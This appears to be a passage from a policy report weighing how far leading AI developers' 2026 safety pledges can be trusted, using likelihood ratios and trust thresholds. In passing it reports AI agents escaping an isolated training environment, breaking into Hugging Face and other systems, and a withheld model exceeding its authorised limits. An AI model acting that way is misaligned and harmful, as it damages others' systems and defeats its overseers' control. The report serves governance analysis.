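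Anthropic also set itself public safety goals. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) states that it achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. The company had called the task a research problem and expressed only moderate confidence in succeeding, so this goal was harder than another it met, which was only to launch some ambitious security projects. But Anthropic chose both goals and judged the results itself.

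These promises mostly required work and openness, and none required the company to withhold a product. The strongest example of a kept commitment from the earlier policy is the introduction of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says it applied them as a precaution because it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. An opportunistic company could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. But Anthropic also says the safeguards came at reasonable cost, so keeping this promise is weaker evidence that it would keep one that required halting a release.

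Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions, including refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the US Defense Department. These decisions may reveal something about the company's type, but Anthropic hadn't promised most of them, so they don't count as commitments kept.

The other developers have kept promises too. OpenAI regularly reports how it has disrupted malicious uses of its systems. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute examine their models directly, and they were the only companies to earn Wang and colleagues' point for sharing information with government. The institute's reviewers praised Google DeepMind's watermarks for AI-generated content. OpenAI, Google and Meta all published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, and Meta rewards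 outsiders who find flaws that could lead to catastrophe.

### What each record supports

| Developer | Main evidence of reliability | Main evidence against | What an assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published promised reports; introduced stricter safeguards; reported its own lapses | Dropped its pledge to pause; repeated intrusions during tests | Rely on it to publish, less on promises that would cost it ground to rivals |
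| OpenAI | Highest score on the White House commitments; allowed government testing | Read its own rule in its favour; Hugging Face break-in | Ask for precise wording and an outside judge |
| Google | Third-highest score; published framework | Apparent week without a new evaluation; voided pause commitments | Check that evaluations cover the model actually in use |
| Meta | Published framework; broad rewards for reporting flaws | Weakened pause pledge; left out a promised test | Too few well-documented cases for a firm view |
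| xAI | Eventually published a framework | Six months late; exceeded its own limit within a week | Don't rely on its stated limits without outside enforcement |
| Mistral and Z.ai | Signed in Seoul | No published framework two years later | Failed an easy test; no record on harder ones |

The evidence supports ranking xAI below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on promise-keeping, but not ranking those three against each other. OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator in Wang and colleagues' study. Anthropic leads in the Safety Index, but that index measures something else, and its evidence collection ended before the July intrusions. Critics have also examined Anthropic's policy more closely than Meta's, partly because Anthropic promised more.

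Developers have hardly ever had to act on their most important promises. An assessor who wants to know whether a developer would delay a valuable model to keep its word may find only one or two clear precedents. With the formula from the river example, a developer that kept its only such promise scores 0.67 and one that broke it scores 0.33, so the whole difference comes from a single event, which may be disputed.

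## Judging AI developers' new pledges

Leading AI developers made another round of pledges between September and the end of November 2026. Their records offer few clear precedents, so an assessor should ask whether a developer that meant to break a given pledge would have acted the same way. If so, the pledge is no evidence of good intentions.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this reasoning to AI companies in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They used the four kinds of cost that Quek tested. One example was Anthropic, which had its Claude chatbot ready in 2022 but held it back until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They read the delay as a costly signal because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, objected to the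 report's criticism of OpenAI.

Anthropic made a real sacrifice, but it was then a small company with few customers to lose. It had far more at stake by February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He committed Anthropic to one unilateral step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's reason for this step. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but, Amodei wrote, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

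The evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

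A developer that meant to break this pledge would still have announced it, then chosen a friendly evaluator, withheld the most revealing documents and insisted on approving whatever the evaluator published. Some of the companies' early conduct looked like this. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate that developer.

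On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms. Six employees of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, now have offices and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content. A developer with something to conceal would probably not have agreed to these terms, so METR's presence is much stronger evidence than the September announcement.

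The other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the original commitment excellent but thinks neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, largely because both have intellectual property to protect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that a team of six can't audit a company like Anthropic because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He would judge the arrangement by whether the team grows as the models become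 more capable.

OpenAI's pledge is harder to assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* mentions only that OpenAI has also said it will let third parties evaluate its models. An assessor should ask OpenAI for the details that Anthropic has given about METR, including how many people will have access and who can stop them from publishing.

### The White House accord

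On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team, and then an outside auditor or evaluator, would check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

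According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. It also adds no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and described the approach as self-policing (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A developer that meant to ignore the accord would have been glad to sign, because signing pleased the president and made a stricter law less urgent. Both xAI, which has a poor record, and Anthropic signed. The signatures therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

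Still, outsiders can check whether a company has the outside auditor and independent board committee the accord calls for, and anyone can ask for the names. The signatories also accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress takes that up and a company lobbies against enforcing what it signed, the lobbying will be stronger evidence of its intentions than the signature.

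### OpenAI's pauses and a withheld model

By early September, OpenAI said it had slowed parts of its model development and paused some internal training over safety concerns. Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that Altman then told staff the company might slow down further, perhaps together with competitors. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said in *People must remain in control of the future* that this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

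OpenAI's pause was plausibly costly, but it followed an incident in which an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment and reached a public chatbot. Nearly any developer would stop a training run after that. OpenAI went further and paused all of its most capable models, which an opportunist would have been less likely to do. If 90 percent of developers that take safety promises seriously would have paused so broadly, and 60 percent of other developers would have, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Outsiders also have little evidence besides OpenAI's word of how much work stopped.

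OpenAI also shelved the October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters relayed this from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision is evidence of a kind that developers' records usually lack, because the model was nearly ready for sale. But a model that exceeds its authority could damage customers' systems and bring lawsuits, so a purely commercial company might have withheld it too. A harder test would be whether a developer withholds a model that customers want and that works well for them, but whose dangers fall mainly on other people.

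### The statements of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law on advanced AI and described steps that Anthropic was already taking. The biggest sacrifice was delaying the next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve the model's security and alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than a hundred to follow.

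Anthropic said that no safety incident had caused the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence than a pause after an accident, because fewer opportunists would have chosen it. Amodei had not promised in September that Anthropic would slow down alone, so the company has done more than it pledged. He called the six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead.

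However, a company with late computer chips or unfinished data could have announced the same delay and called it caution. Outsiders never saw the original schedule. METR might be able to find dated plans showing that everything else was ready in November, which would rule out late chips or unfinished data as the cause.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained, more capable model in research to improve the next generation. Work on security and safety is exempt. The wait is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei wants a legal minimum of about 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait may be a small sacrifice if Anthropic would spend the time testing the model anyway. Because the wait is only a trial, Anthropic could abandon it without breaking a promise. Anthropic has revised firmer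 commitments before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company revised a 2023 promise to define its next safety level in advance.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, while Google has released four such models since mid-October. The pause is the easiest of Anthropic's steps to monitor because everyone would notice a new model, but Anthropic decides when its detection is good enough to resume releases.

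Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. The promise depends on what Anthropic believes, so the company could keep building AI indefinitely and nobody could prove it had broken the promise.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their statement a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen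 to a company that ignored it. Until OpenAI answers these questions, no conduct could count as a breach, so the statement does not bind the company, though it may be a useful opening offer in negotiations.

OpenAI did give something up by publishing its models' scores on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It wants developers to set the limits using this measure and other tests. Outsiders can't verify the scores, because they come from OpenAI's internal code, and its chief scientist concedes that they are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The measure also misses improvements from having a model reason step by step, so a developer's models could become more dangerous without moving closer to a limit.

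Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, reported on 4 December that Brockman, in a separate memo, had made "time-discounted revenue" OpenAI's guiding measure before it goes public in 2027. The term usually means that money counts for more the sooner it arrives. The memo suggests that delaying a profitable model will become harder to justify inside the company. It doesn't show that OpenAI plans to break its word, since any company preparing for the stock market cares about revenue.

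| Pledge or action | Cost to the developer | Who can check it | What binds the developer | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Exposure of failings and some secrets | METR, within limits | Published terms and METR's freedom to object | Partly carried out |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | The same, if access is real | Depends on the terms | Reputation | Announced, with less detail |
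| White House accord | Little to sign; more to carry out | Outside auditors that the companies choose | Reputation | Signed; test it by the auditors and committees |
| OpenAI's September pause | Lost training time | Mainly OpenAI | Reputation | Carried out, by its own account |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost or delayed sales | Anyone can see a release | OpenAI's own decision | October release shelved |
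| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | METR, if it sees the plans | Reputation | Under way until January |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Up to two weeks of research | METR, if it sees usage records | Nothing; it is a trial | Being tested |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | None until someone sets a limit | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Proposal only |

### Why the companies might hold back

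The companies' leaders may believe their own warnings. Amodei wrote that systems only somewhat more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to slow down, though a sincere leader can still abandon a pledge when a competitor gets ahead.

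The restraint may instead be a response to legal and security trouble. Both companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had opened an inquiry into the industry. Both companies had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists marketing before a share sale as a common reading of Amodei's September essay. If these pressures explain the restraint, the precautions are real but may weaken once investigators and investors lose interest.

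Others think the companies want rules that protect their position. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules for frontier developers favour those that can afford large legal teams. He added that Amodei said much about aligning AI but didn't address how to align the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

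The objection has some merit. Audits and resident evaluators are a heavier burden for a company just reaching the frontier than for Anthropic, and Amodei's support for restricting chip exports to China would also hold back competitors. But parts of his proposal would hurt Anthropic. A waiting period mainly slows whichever company is ahead. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company looking for protection would be more likely to ask for one national rule and immunity from lawsuits.

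Even if Sacks is right about the motive, Anthropic may still keep its pledges. A company that hopes to shape a law has good reason to behave well while legislators are watching. The explanations predict different outcomes when the pressure changes.

| Future event | If the restraint is sincere | If it answers legal exposure | If it seeks an advantage over smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready in January and a competitor is about to release a better model | Anthropic waits | It waits only if investigators are still watching | It waits while Congress is considering a law |
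| The FTC ends its inquiry without action | Evaluators keep their access | Their access shrinks | They keep it while a law is pending |
| A bill exempts small developers and adds duties for the largest | The companies support it | They ask for limits on liability | They oppose the exemption |

A developer's statements to investors may provide another clue. People who buy shares in a company can sue if its registration document contains a materially false statement, so a developer that repeats its pledge there as a firm commitment takes a legal risk that it avoids in an essay. If the document instead warns that safety policies may change at any time, investors and the public should both believe the warning.

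### An assessment at a threshold of 0.98

Suppose a legislature must decide whether to rely on Anthropic's pledge to delay training until its safeguards are good enough, or to pass a law requiring the delay. If Anthropic keeps its word, relying on the pledge avoids the burden of the law, which is 1 unit. If Anthropic breaks its word, the legislature loses 50 units. Relying on the pledge is therefore better only if the probability that Anthropic keeps it is above the trust threshold of 50/51, or about 0.98.

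Anthropic had pledged to pause but rewrote that pledge before facing a clear test of it, so this example starts with even odds that it will keep the new one. If 80 percent of developers that would keep the new pledge would have let METR in on these terms, against 40 percent of those that would break it, the likelihood ratio is 2. If the figures for the six-week delay without an incident are 50 and 25 percent, that ratio is also 2. The accord and the general statements have ratios near 1, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

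This is probably generous, because both gestures could come from the same wish to impress investors, in which case multiplying their ratios counts some of the evidence twice. A legislator who started at a probability of one third would reach only 0.67, and one who started at two thirds would reach 0.89, both well short of 0.98.

More evidence of the same kind is unlikely to close the gap. If the odds start even, a single gesture that 80 percent of honest developers would make could reach the threshold only if fewer than 1.6 percent of the others would make it too. With a uniform prior, a developer would need to keep 50 promises in a row that it was tempted to break, which would take 25 years at two such tests a year.

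The ratio of 50 is also based on the assumption that the law costs $4 billion and a broken pledge always leads to $200 billion of damage. If only one breach in ten leads to that damage, the average loss is $20 billion, the ratio is 5, and the threshold falls to 0.83. People who disagree about whether to trust Anthropic may really disagree about how often a broken pledge would end in disaster.

Verification can lower the threshold, as it did with the inspector at the dam. Suppose a breach causes a loss of 2 units instead of 50 if someone catches and stops it in time.

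| Share of breaches caught and stopped | Average loss from a breach | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 26.0 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 0.87 |
| 96% | 3.9 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 0.71 |

At an estimate of 0.80, evaluators would have to catch about 96 percent of breaches, and someone would have to stop every breach they caught. Krell's doubts about a team of six suggest that catching that many would be hard. Stopping them all is a bigger problem, because METR can publish a warning but can't halt a training run. If evaluators caught 96 percent but authorities stopped only half of those in time, the threshold would still be above 0.96. The legislature should therefore not rely on the pledge alone. It would do better to give evaluators a legal right of access and an official the power to act on what they find.

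### What regulators can enforce

The European Commission has the strongest general powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

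Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would gain $500 million by breaking a rule. The maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, so a greater than one-in-three chance of paying it would remove the incentive. California's SB 53 caps each penalty at $1 million, which would not deter this developer even if the state caught every breach.

SB 53 may still be a useful source of information. Large developers must follow their published frameworks, explain any material change to them, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A pledge in a chief executive's essay becomes enforceable under these duties only if the company puts it in its framework. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will add a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million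 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws deal better with models on sale than with models in training. The November pledges mainly concern what happens inside a company before release. Amodei's proposed law would cover that period by requiring a risk assessment when training starts and letting officials stop training or internal use that is too dangerous. No such federal law exists, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

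The FTC can act without a new AI law, because breaking a public promise to customers can be a deceptive practice. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and put the company under a binding order in 2012. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The large penalty came only after a second failure, which would be too late if the first breach did irreversible harm. The FTC would also have to show that a safety pledge was specific enough to mislead someone, and OpenAI's proposed limits may be too vague for that.

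### What the public can do

Members of the public can refuse to work for an AI developer, buy from it or invest in it, though they can't inspect its training runs or fine it. Amodei claims that when new employees tell competitors they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those competitors almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is plausible because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers.

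Employees can also make a problem public. In July more than 1,000 staff at the major AI companies signed a petition calling for a way to slow AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and his post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives drew more than 150 million views. Amodei's first essay appeared four days after Coxon quit, but Amodei gave other reasons for writing it, so the timing doesn't prove that the protest influenced him.

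Opinion polls found low trust in AI companies even before the break-ins of 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55 percent of the AI experts Pew surveyed. Gallup and Bentley University found in May 2025 that 31 percent of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21 percent two years earlier. Both surveys asked about companies in general, so they can't show whether people trust Anthropic more than xAI.

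General distrust does little to change a developer's incentives, because it hurts companies that keep their promises as well as those that don't. Customers and job applicants would have more influence if they chose between companies based on things they can check themselves, such as whether METR has published its findings, whether each company that signed the accord has named its auditor, and what Anthropic announces in January. Voters can also ask for enforcement. In another Gallup survey in 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.
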